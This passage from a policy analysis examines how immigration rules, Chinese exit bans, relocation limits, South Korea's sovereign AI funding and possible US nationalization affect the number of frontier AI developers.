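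Another obstacle to removing a developer is the government's need for the models. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" even as he threatened to ban it, and other agencies were soon using Mythos. Three American companies share the lead, so removing one would leave the military with two suppliers of the best models and weaken its position in the next negotiation.

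## Immigration rules, exit bans and limits on relocation

A developer with money and chips still needs people who know how to train a frontier model, and few people do. Governments use visas, security clearances and employment law to influence where these people can work, and China also stops some of them from leaving the country. A government can also prevent a company from moving abroad, which limits how many blocs could host a frontier developer.

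### How many people it takes

The Economist counted 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing, design and leadership staff. A June 2026 study by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, found that DeepSeek's seven main papers have 356 authors, only 31 of whom appear on all seven.

Researchers raise e in the formula e × c ≥ T, where e is the capability a developer gets from each unit of compute. Much of what they know is unpublished, such as which training methods failed and how to keep a run going on tens of thousands of chips. A new developer that hires a few of them can skip months of expensive experiments.

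Many recent entrants began with people leaving an existing developer. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 Elon Musk started xAI with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral. DeepSeek is an exception, since Liang Wenfeng started it from within his hedge fund.

Experienced founders alone are not enough to bring a new company to the frontier. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, both former leaders of OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines respectively. They raised billions of dollars, but neither company was among the nine developers closest to the frontier in June 2026.

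An established company can also use its money to attract talent. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025, Meta hired researchers from its competitors for a new "superintelligence" laboratory, and by October 2026 it ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis' index. Meta also spent heavily on data centres, so the hiring alone does not explain its ranking.

### Where the researchers come from

The best data on top AI researchers come from studies of who publishes at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives figures for 2019, based on 675 authors, and for 2022. The Economist used the same method on 600 papers from December 2025, with almost 4,000 authors.

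| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half | about half |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |

These figures probably overstate China's strength at the frontier. Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while many of the best American researchers work at companies that publish little.

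The United States has kept most of the Chinese researchers it already had. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese-origin authors who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. But losing one researcher can matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, the top-scoring Chinese developer in October 2026.

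Fewer Chinese graduates now leave China. About a third of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China worked in the country in 2019, and 68 percent did in 2025. According to the Hoover Institution, 145 of DeepSeek's 271 authors with known affiliations (53.5 percent) have worked only at Chinese institutions, so American visa rules could not have stopped them from building DeepSeek.

Immigration rules could do more damage to American developers. Among authors at American institutions in 2025, about 35 percent had a first degree from China, the same share as had one from the United States. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that many Chinese researchers have trouble getting visas and avoid travelling for fear that officials won't let them back in. It also reports that Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google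 partly because he objected to Anthropic's statements about China. A move like that shifts talent between two American developers but doesn't change how many developers there are.

### Immigrant founders

Immigrants founded or cofounded 455 of the 775 private American start-ups worth at least $1 billion, or 59 percent, according to the National Foundation for American Policy's *Immigrants Have Founded or Cofounded 59% of America's Billion-Dollar Companies* (2026). The share is similar in AI. Institute for Progress' *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025) found that immigrants had founded or cofounded 25 of the 42 American companies on Forbes magazine's list of 50 promising AI start-ups, or 60 percent.

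These shares look large partly because most start-ups have several founders. CSET's *Most of America's Most Promising AI Startups Have Immigrant Founders* shows that 42 percent of the founders on the 2019 Forbes list were immigrants, but 66 percent of the companies had at least one immigrant founder. Also, few companies on these lists train frontier models. The two that matter most here are OpenAI, whose immigrant founders include Musk, Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, and Anthropic, which has one founder born in Britain. Anthropic might well exist without him, but it is harder to say that OpenAI would have reached the frontier without Sutskever, who led its research for years.

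### The $100,000 visa fee

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire skilled foreign workers, and the main quota allows about 85,000 new visas a year. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on each new petition for a worker outside the country. Employers previously paid between $1,700 and $4,500, according to TechTarget's *U.S. court block of H-1B visa fee adds to uncertainty*.

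Courts disagree on whether the $100,000 H-1B fee is legal. A federal court in Washington upheld it in December 2025 (The National Law Review's *$100K H-1B Fee Case Fast-Tracked in Federal Appeals Court* (2026)). On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin of Massachusetts struck it down in a case that 20 states had brought. He ruled that the president can restrict entry to the country but cannot impose a tax without Congress (Financial Express' *Can Trump reinstate the $100,000 H-1B fee?*). On 24 July an appeals court refused to restore the fee while the government appeals (The National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026)).

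In September, Trump nevertheless extended the fee until September 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* says the government still can't collect it during the appeal. Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026) predicts that officials will argue the court's ruling doesn't cover the new proclamation, which would lead to another lawsuit.

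The fee is small for a frontier developer. Suppose that a new company brings in 100 researchers from abroad:

100 × $100,000 = $10 million

That is 0.7 percent of the $1.4 billion cost of a 10^27 FLOP training run on H100s. The fee is a bigger problem for an ordinary start-up that has raised $2 million, because one petition would use 5 percent of that money. Such companies rarely become frontier developers, though some of their employees may later found one.

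The fee also doesn't apply to foreign students who switch to an H-1B visa without leaving the United States, and student visas are the usual way immigrant founders enter the country. CSET estimates that 72 percent of the immigrant founders on the 2019 Forbes list first came on student visas. A separate proposal from August 2026 would charge employers $103,265 for each new worker under the H-1B quota, including students already in the country. If it takes effect, it will probably matter more than the existing fee.

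There is no direct evidence that the fee has stopped anyone from founding or staffing a frontier developer. *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year* (Caldwell, 2026) reports that employers had paid it for more than 700 petitions by September 2026. The White House reports that requests for workers from abroad fell by nearly 97 percent over two years, but doesn't say how many involved AI researchers. *$100,000 H-1B visa fee extended by another year* (Hindustan Times) reports that the biggest outsourcing companies cut their registrations by 92 percent, while the share of applicants with an American master's degree or higher rose from 45 to 66 percent. A separate rule that favours higher-paid applicants contributed to these changes and should help frontier developers.

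BCG's *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) predicts that American immigration policy will do little short-term harm to the general AI workforce of 488,000 people, but could significantly reduce the next generation of top researchers when combined with cuts to public research funding. Officials can waive the fee for companies they consider to be in the national interest, which gives them another way to favour one developer over another.

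### Security clearances and non-compete clauses

Foreign nationals generally can't get an American security clearance, so developers could lose a large part of their staff if the government required one for all frontier work. Roughly 72 of GPT-5's 483 contributors, or about 15 percent, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, though some may be American citizens. The Fable 5 order briefly had a similar effect on Anthropic's foreign employees.

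Non-compete clauses forbid employees to join or found a competitor for some time after leaving. California doesn't enforce them, so people can leave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, all based there, and start a competing company immediately. British courts enforce them if they are reasonable, and Chinese law allows them for up to two years if the employer pays compensation. Frontier models improve so quickly that much of what a researcher knows would be out of date after a year's wait. A state could, without spending any money, make new frontier developers more likely by copying California's rule.

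### China's visas and exit bans

China is trying to attract researchers as well as keep them. Since October 2025, young foreign science and technology graduates have been able to apply for its K visa without a job offer. There is no public evidence that the visa has brought frontier researchers to China. Chinese citizens don't need a visa to return, and they have been doing so in larger numbers. The Economist found that 12 percent of NeurIPS authors from China with a foreign graduate degree had returned by 2019, and 28 percent by 2025. State programmes offer some returnees salaries above $100,000, research grants and help with housing.

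Beijing has also made it harder for AI specialists to leave China. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives to avoid travelling to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any trip abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says officials chose people for their importance to the country, not just their seniority. It is unclear how many people the restrictions cover. In September, Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children also need approval, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026),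 a Ukrainian summary.

A regulation in force since 15 September gives the Chinese government a formal power to ban citizens from leaving the country if they break export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security (CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*, 2026). This power is narrower than the reported travel approvals, which don't depend on a violation. But one scholar told AFP that China can define such violations vaguely and change the definition easily (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). The Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) found no reported use of the power by 6 November.

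Exit limits make it harder for Chinese researchers to start a developer abroad or join an American one, but they don't stop people from moving between companies in China. Luo Fuli, for example, worked on DeepSeek's models before she joined Xiaomi's MiMo team in 2025.

The limits could also backfire. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that returning to China may now be a one-way journey. That could discourage future founders like Yang Zhilin from going back. Ambitious engineers may also leave earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important. The available data on returning researchers end in 2025, so they can't show whether either is happening.

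### Could an American developer leave?

A developer unhappy with American policy might want to move the whole company abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published in 2026 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the president could block the move without a vote in Congress.

To escape American control, the company would have to move its chips, money, staff and model weights. Shipping the chips abroad counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell them, so the government could block the move under existing export rules. For money and weights, the president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets him freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, once he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Almost any relocation would involve a foreign bank,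 landlord or government, so IEEPA could apply even to a company that left its chips behind.

Redwood Research argues that a frontier developer couldn't leave the United States secretly, because it would have to move millions of chips and smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time. If it abandoned its chips and started again, it would need new ones from manufacturers that depend on American technology. It would also lose its American investors and any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States.

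The legal argument is mostly convincing. Courts have ruled against Trump's IEEPA tariffs, but Redwood Research points out that tariffs are taxes, whereas an asset freeze is a ban. Judge Sorokin made a similar distinction about the visa fee. The Fable 5 order also showed how quickly the government can apply export law to a model.

IEEPA is a weaker legal basis for restricting model weights, because it doesn't allow the president to block the export of "informational materials". In 2020 federal courts relied on that exception when they halted a ban on TikTok, and a developer could argue that it covers weights too. The government could then turn to export law, and a court case lasting months would probably hurt the company more than the state.

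Redwood Research is less certain about the politics, but expects officials to block even a move to an allied country, since the United States would lose influence over the company. A developer could try to move gradually by building its new data centres abroad. But it would still need American chips, and the US government already requires licences to export them to many countries.

Researchers are harder to keep in the United States than companies, because the country has no equivalent of China's travel approvals. Redwood Research doubts that researchers who left would remember enough to compete with American developers. The history of Anthropic and xAI suggests that departing researchers can build a frontier developer within a few years, but both companies had American chips and capital. Mistral had experienced founders but less of both, and it remains well behind the frontier.

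China would probably block a relocation too. Manus, a Chinese AI company, moved to Singapore and sold itself to Meta for $2 billion, but Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China. New rules on foreign investment, in force since July 2026, may also apply to a company based abroad if its founders still spend time in China, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

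A third bloc is therefore unlikely to get a frontier developer by persuading one to move there. A developer that moved from California to Canada or Britain would still be in the American bloc. A Gulf state would have to build its own developer by recruiting researchers one at a time and buying chips that need an American licence. For now, only two blocs can host frontier developers. This also means a developer facing strict rules at home can't credibly threaten to leave, so those rules are more likely to slow it down or close it than to send it abroad.

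## Public money for new national developers

A government that can't persuade a frontier developer to move to its territory can fund a new one. Several governments have tried this since 2023, mostly because they don't want their companies and armed forces to depend on American or Chinese models, an aim they call sovereign AI. South Korea is the clearest case, because its government directly decides how many developers to fund and has changed that number several times.

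### What the state has to supply

A grant pays for chips, data and staff, while a public supercomputer provides computing time. A guaranteed purchase gives a developer revenue, but usually only once it has a model to sell. A selection contest determines which developers receive this help and how many do.

Public money adds a frontier developer only if the recipient reaches the entry threshold T, which is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 for a developer twelve months behind. If T keeps growing 4.4 times a year, as OpenAI's compute did in 2025, a state that buys just enough chips to reach T today will have 23 percent of the required compute after one year and 5 percent after two. A single grant can pay for a good model, but the developer needs new public money every year or large revenues of its own to stay at the frontier.

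### South Korea's contest

In August 2025 the South Korean science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It turned down others, including Kakao, KT and the start-up Motif Technologies, and planned to eliminate one team every six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. The government initially put about 200 billion won ($136 million) into the project, The Korea Times (2025) reported.

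The target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in late October 2026, that would have required a score of 56, which only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reached.

Teams in South Korea's sovereign AI project had to train their models from scratch. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud, once a favourite, because it had fine-tuned existing foreign models, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. A team with few chips could probably get a better model sooner by adapting a Chinese one. But without the rule, the state could fund these teams and still have no model developed independently of foreign ones.

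NC AI was also eliminated in January, which left three teams instead of the four the ministry wanted. The ministry opened an extra round to fill the spot, but Naver, NC AI and Kakao all declined to enter. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026), one start-up official said that forming and running a large consortium was a heavy burden in itself. Motif took the open spot.

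The second evaluation, in August, gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert reviews and 25 for user ratings. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the teams' scores on Artificial Analysis' index, and Kim (2026) gives the totals:

| Team | Artificial Analysis index | Contest total (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 |
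| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 65.8 |

The ministry eliminated Motif, although its model ranked tenth in the world on the index and first among models from outside the United States and China. Only 4 points separated the best and worst teams in the benchmark category, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index had little effect on the result. The ministry said Motif had done less well on usability and applicability, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026).

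That is a reasonable way to choose a model for Korean industry, but it works poorly for choosing a frontier developer. At the ministry's request, Artificial Analysis checked whether Motif had tuned its model to the tests, which would have justified giving the index less weight. It found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, according to a Korean report, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026).

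The same report puts the support for each remaining team at about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for six months, worth 40 billion won (about $30 million). At half of their peak speed, those chips could perform:

1,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 1.56 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.5 percent of the compute needed for a 10^27 FLOP training run, assuming the team uses every chip for one run and none for experiments. The teams are large companies or have large partners, so they can add their own chips, but the state contributes the equivalent of only about 2,300 H100s.

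LG, one of the contestants, opened its newest model, K-EXAONE 2.5, to developers free of charge in November. In LG's own tests, it narrowly beat DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on three of four measures of agent ability and lost to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on three of four. V4.1 Flash is one of DeepSeek's lighter models, not its best, as 이 (2026) points out in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*.

### A separate attempt at the frontier

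Money Today (2026) reported that by August the ministry was considering a major restructuring of the contest because the gap to the frontier was so large. But it kept the contest, with two winners to be chosen in February 2027, and added a frontier programme that starts in March 2027. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government planned to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in the new programme and to require matching private money.

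Most of the money, 3.85 trillion won, is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Another 800 billion won would pay for about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The 2027 budget, which parliament passed on 2 December, contains 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). That sum probably includes most of the programme.

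In *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026), Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, explained the change. Companies and experts had told the ministry that Korea could keep up only by concentrating its resources, and that 1,000 chips per team were too few. China faces the same problem, because its chips are spread across many developers.

Concentration raises the question of who gets the chips. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that the ministry first planned to give the work to the contest's two winners. But a jump from about 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism, so the ministry chose an open call in which the state buys a stake, according to 이 (2026), in *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다"*. The ministry has not decided whether to set up a new company or how much of it the public would own. One opposition lawmaker said a company with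 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from private investors could become a monopoly for a favoured group.

Ten thousand Vera Rubin chips equal about 88,000 H100s on Nvidia's figures for eight-bit speed. They could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in a little over four months, which is a big step up from the contest. But they amount to only about 5 percent of the 2026 threshold, and the threshold will be higher by the time the chips are running.

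Large American companies spend far more. Google's parent company, Alphabet, put about $91 billion into capital projects in 2025 and began 2026 with plans to spend roughly twice that. Compared with the lower figure, the Korean programme comes to:

$3.5 billion / $91 billion ≈ 3.8 percent

Alphabet spent that much every two weeks in 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, because Alphabet also builds data centres for its search engine and cloud customers, while Korea would spend the whole sum on one goal. Adding the 11 trillion won of private money that the lawmaker mentioned would bring the total to about $12 billion, or 13 percent of Alphabet's spending that year. President Lee Jae Myung proposed $16 billion for AI and semiconductors in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026), but even that is less than a fifth of what Alphabet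 spent in 2025.

Ryu called it unrealistic to compete with American companies on equal terms. He wants a model nearly as good as China's best open models, which were about seven months behind the leader in June. A Korean developer that matched them would therefore count as a frontier developer under a nine-month limit. DeepSeek and Moonshot reached that level with far fewer than 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so a Korean developer could conceivably do the same, but its researchers would have to be about as efficient as the best Chinese ones. Bae himself told parliament that resources alone would not produce a model like Anthropic's Mythos.

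A Korean frontier model might also draw users away from the two contest winners. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to prefer the stronger model and doubts that the contest would still be needed. The ministry replies that industry also needs cheaper, specialised models.

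Public purchases could keep some of the other developers going. The 2027 budget proposal included 250 billion won for free public chatbots that run on Korean models. Consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT will provide them, and the ministry expects enough capacity for 10 million users a day. A fund that combines state and private money had put more than 8 trillion won into AI-related firms by November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Public Growth Fund to invest over 10 trillion won in AI-related sectors*. Many of these firms probably don't train models, though.

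### Other national programmes

Other governments have budgets of a similar size or smaller, apart from the European Union. The amounts below are plans announced by early 2026, and most cover several years.

| Government | Public money | Notable model with public support |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €20 billion fund for up to five AI gigafactories | EuroLLM-22B |
| Japan | About ¥1 trillion ($6 billion) over five years for a domestic developer | PLaMo-100B, from Preferred Networks |
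| India | ₹103.7 billion ($1.2 billion) over five years | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model |
| United Arab Emirates | No clear total | Falcon 180B, from a state research institute |
| United Kingdom | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit | No large base model |

Like Korea, India chose companies and lent them chips. It promised Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months, more computing power than a Korean team got. The Emirates went further, with the state itself developing models. Its Falcon 180B was one of the best open-weight models when it came out in 2023, but its successors did not keep up, which is consistent with a frontier threshold that rises every year.

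Only the EU's gigafactories would be large enough to support a frontier developer. Each would hold about 100,000 advanced chips. If these were Vera Rubins, one site would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, or half of the 2026 threshold. But the EU intends the gigafactories to serve many companies and researchers. A frontier developer would need most of a site to itself, and the other users would object for the same reason that Korean lawmakers did. Several states could also own a developer together, which raises different problems of control.

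Mistral, Europe's best developer, grew mostly on private money, though public support helped. It released Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 and scored 26 on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard at the end of that month, compared with 59 for Google and 32 for DeepSeek. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, has taken part in several of Mistral's funding rounds. In the €1.7 billion round of 2025, the Dutch company ASML supplied €1.3 billion, and all the other investors, including Bpifrance, supplied €400 million combined. Mistral also used an EU-funded supercomputer in its early work and sells to the French armed forces.

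No programme has clearly added a frontier developer. Motif comes closest, since its score of 47 in August was not far below those of the six developers that had scored above 50 on the index in July. Artificial Analysis then changed its tests, so Motif's score can't be compared with Mistral's 26. Motif also owes only part of its success to the state, which rejected it in 2025 and later supported it for about half a year before eliminating it. The programmes have produced capable followers, some with their own lineages. Most belong to the American bloc, so success in Korea, Japan or Europe would add to that bloc's count rather than create a third bloc.

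### A publicly owned American developer

The United States already has frontier developers, so the case for a public one there depends on who controls them. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt University paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, proposes that the federal government build its own data centres, train models on them, organise public data and hire the necessary staff. The public developer would work alongside private companies rather than take one over. The government would also regulate the private AI industry like a utility, for example by making cloud providers serve every customer on equal terms. That rule could also increase the number of developers, because cloud companies could no longer keep scarce chips for their own models.

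Supporters of public AI argue that a government with its own models could bargain for better prices, judge companies' products more accurately and work on unprofitable problems. It also would not depend on a contractor that might withhold a critical service over a political disagreement. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood, an engineer who has worked on government supercomputers and in the AI industry, asks when a major technology company has ever done that. Anthropic did not withdraw Claude in its later dispute with the Pentagon. Its limits on military use still make the worry about dependence harder to dismiss, though they don't settle whether the government should be free of such limits.

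Lockwood's main objection is about staffing. The Vanderbilt paper predicts "more affordable mission-driven staff", but he replies that nobody with the right skills is affordable by government standards. Meta's hiring in 2025 suggests he is right about pay. Higher pay alone would not be enough, because good engineers also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports them.

He also points out that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation already build national supercomputers through contractors, so the government doesn't need to own every layer of the technology. This argument weakens the case for a fully public supply chain more than the case for a public developer. The government owns most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, but contractors run them and employ the staff, who are therefore not on civil-service pay scales. A public AI laboratory could work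 the same way.

His objection to the cost of duplicating private infrastructure is harder to answer. Korea's budget works out at about $33,000 per H100-equivalent, so 1.7 million would cost about $55 billion. A public developer with no paying customers might need only half as many, since OpenAI used roughly half of its compute to serve users. That would still cost about $28 billion, or about three times the National Science Foundation's annual budget, and the developer would need a larger sum the next year to stay at the frontier.

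Congress could afford to fund a public laboratory. But unless Nvidia and its suppliers can make more chips, the laboratory would have to outbid private companies for the existing supply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could probably stay at the frontier with fewer chips, but a company near the threshold, such as xAI, might drop out, leaving the number of frontier developers unchanged.

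## Nationalization and government control of US developers

The US government could take over or steer existing developers instead of building its own laboratory. It can own part of a company without controlling it. For example, it has owned about 10 percent of Intel since August 2025 but has no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. It can also exercise control over a company that someone else owns. U.S. Steel belongs to Japan's Nippon Steel, but the US government has a "golden share" that lets it veto some of the company's decisions.

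Neither nationalization nor government control by itself changes the number of frontier developers. A government could reduce the number to one without owning any of them, by ordering them all to pool their work in a single training run. It could also seize them all and leave them separate. When President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952, he asked the head of each company to keep running its mills, so the companies stayed separate.

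### What the law allows

Of these powers, the Defense Production Act of 1950 is the broadest that a president could use without a new law, though Congress has to renew it every few years. It lets the president make a company accept defence orders and fill them before any others. A president could use it to give the military priority access to the computing capacity that serves Claude or ChatGPT.

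It is less clear that he could make a developer retrain a model. Commerce Department rules let a supplier refuse an order if the buyer rejects the supplier's regular terms of sale or wants something the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could argue that its usage limits are regular terms, and that it doesn't sell a version of Claude without them. No court has settled this, because the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026 but then used procurement law instead. Even if the government won, it would need the company's own researchers to do the retraining.

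The act's allocation power could have a larger effect on the number of developers. It lets the president direct scarce materials, services and facilities to national defence, so he could send Nvidia's chips to one developer and leave its competitors short. He would first have to find that the chips were scarce and essential to defence, and that the military could not get enough of them without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Researchers at the other developers could not stop this by resigning, and some would probably move to the developer that received the chips.

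The government can also use the act to demand information, and few researchers would resign over a reporting requirement. Biden's 2023 order used this power to require reports, including on safety tests and large computing clusters. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", usually market value. It could take data centres, chips and model weights, and probably unpublished training methods too, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. But a president needs a law that authorises the taking, and none clearly covers a whole AI company. The Defense Production Act let presidents requisition property until 1953, when Congress allowed that part to lapse.

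The government can't seize a company's employees, because they are not property, and without them the weights lose their value quickly. If nobody could train a successor to a seized model while other developers kept improving theirs at the same pace, even the best model would fall outside a nine-month limit after nine months.

Truman acted without such a law. He wanted to prevent a strike during the Korean War and claimed that the Constitution gave him the power to do so. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three, despite the war. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president defies its will. Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. It has not made a similar decision about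 AI companies, so a president who seized one might have a slightly better case than Truman did.

When Truman seized the steel mills, the steelworkers' union called off its strike, so the workers stayed. A president who seized an AI developer might not keep its staff, because researchers who opposed the seizure could leave for another company.

Researchers would find it harder to escape a secrecy law by resigning. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI, because ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns or controls. Researchers who left a developer could then not use its secret methods at a new company without permission, which would make it harder to start a new frontier developer, as former OpenAI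 employees did with Anthropic. Followers would also learn less from the leaders, so they would need more compute to avoid falling further behind. The First Amendment might limit such a law, since much AI research is already public.

Congress could go further and buy the developers, take voting shares in them or require licences. In November Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block training runs and releases, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the objection that such rules protect large developers from small ones. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as early contingency planning. Even Congress would have to pay for a company it took,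 and it could not force the company's staff to work, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude.

### If the researchers leave

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former employee of a frontier developer, imagines how coercion could ruin the company that the government wants to control. The government forces the developer to hand over its models and then retrain one without its refusals. Employees stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four crucial people leave within a month, and the reorganisation slows everyone else. Investors begin to fear a seizure, so the company can't raise the money it has promised to spend on compute. The government bails it out in return for board seats and more classified work, which slows it further. In the end, the state controls a company that is no longer at the frontier, and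 the number of frontier developers has fallen by one without a merger or closure.

The scenario is a thought experiment, and events in 2026 support only part of it. The government blacklisted Anthropic and made it take two models offline, yet the company still sold $81.3 billion of shares in its stock-market debut in November, as Day reports in *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (2026). Investors were evidently willing to accept considerable political risk. But the government never forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, which is what drives the researchers out in the scenario.

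Staff may also lose this protection as AI takes over more of the research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can collapse under pressure, but if it came to depend on 15 executives and automated research, it would be more like an ordinary defence contractor. jhallard therefore thinks the government might do best to wait, and calls this "nationalization by patience". If that is right, a takeover would become less destructive just as AI approached transformative capability.

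### Control in stages

The idea of soft nationalization emerged in 2024 in response to predictions that the United States would merge its developers into a new Manhattan Project. On this view, the government will want more control as AI becomes more important to national security, but it will rarely need to own anything. It can choose from many measures and use stronger ones as its concerns grow. Oversight, for example, could start with reporting and progress to permanent inspectors inside a company, as at nuclear power plants. Influence over management could start with an adviser and end with officials choosing the chief executive, as they did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

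A full takeover would be expensive, would face years of lawsuits and might cause the United States to lose its lead over China. The government would therefore attempt it only if weaker measures failed. Supporters of this prediction accept that a severe enough crisis could prove them wrong.

The Cairo Review describes a similar path in three stages. The government has taken at least some steps in each:

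| Stage | What the state gains | Steps taken by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports, model tests, knowledge of large computing clusters | Mandatory reporting from 2023, since revoked; voluntary testing by a Commerce Department centre |
| Conditional permission | A say over which models come out and who can use them | Voluntary early access under the June order; the Fable 5 shutdown; the staggered release of GPT-5.6 |
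| Operational integration | Classified development, secure sites, power to direct chips and electricity | Contracts and clearances for classified work; no known order directing a developer's chips |

The stages have not come in order. The government had no mandatory reporting rule for frontier models when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The Cairo Review predicts that more control will come from improvised responses to crises like this one than from new laws.

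None of the steps so far has removed a developer, but the final stage could. The article predicts that developers will end up like defence contractors, which are privately owned but depend on the state. By the Pentagon's count, the number of major American aerospace and defence contractors has fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s, partly because the Pentagon encouraged mergers when its budget shrank. Cuts in government spending would put much less pressure on AI developers to merge, since they earn most of their money from other customers.

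### Proposals for public stakes

OpenAI has been the most willing to give the government shares. Altman suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. By July 2026 he wanted every leading AI company to give the public a 5 percent stake (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion.

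Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, published in June, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies, payable in shares. An independent seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent a year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American. His estimate implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion, so most of the money would have to come from companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic.

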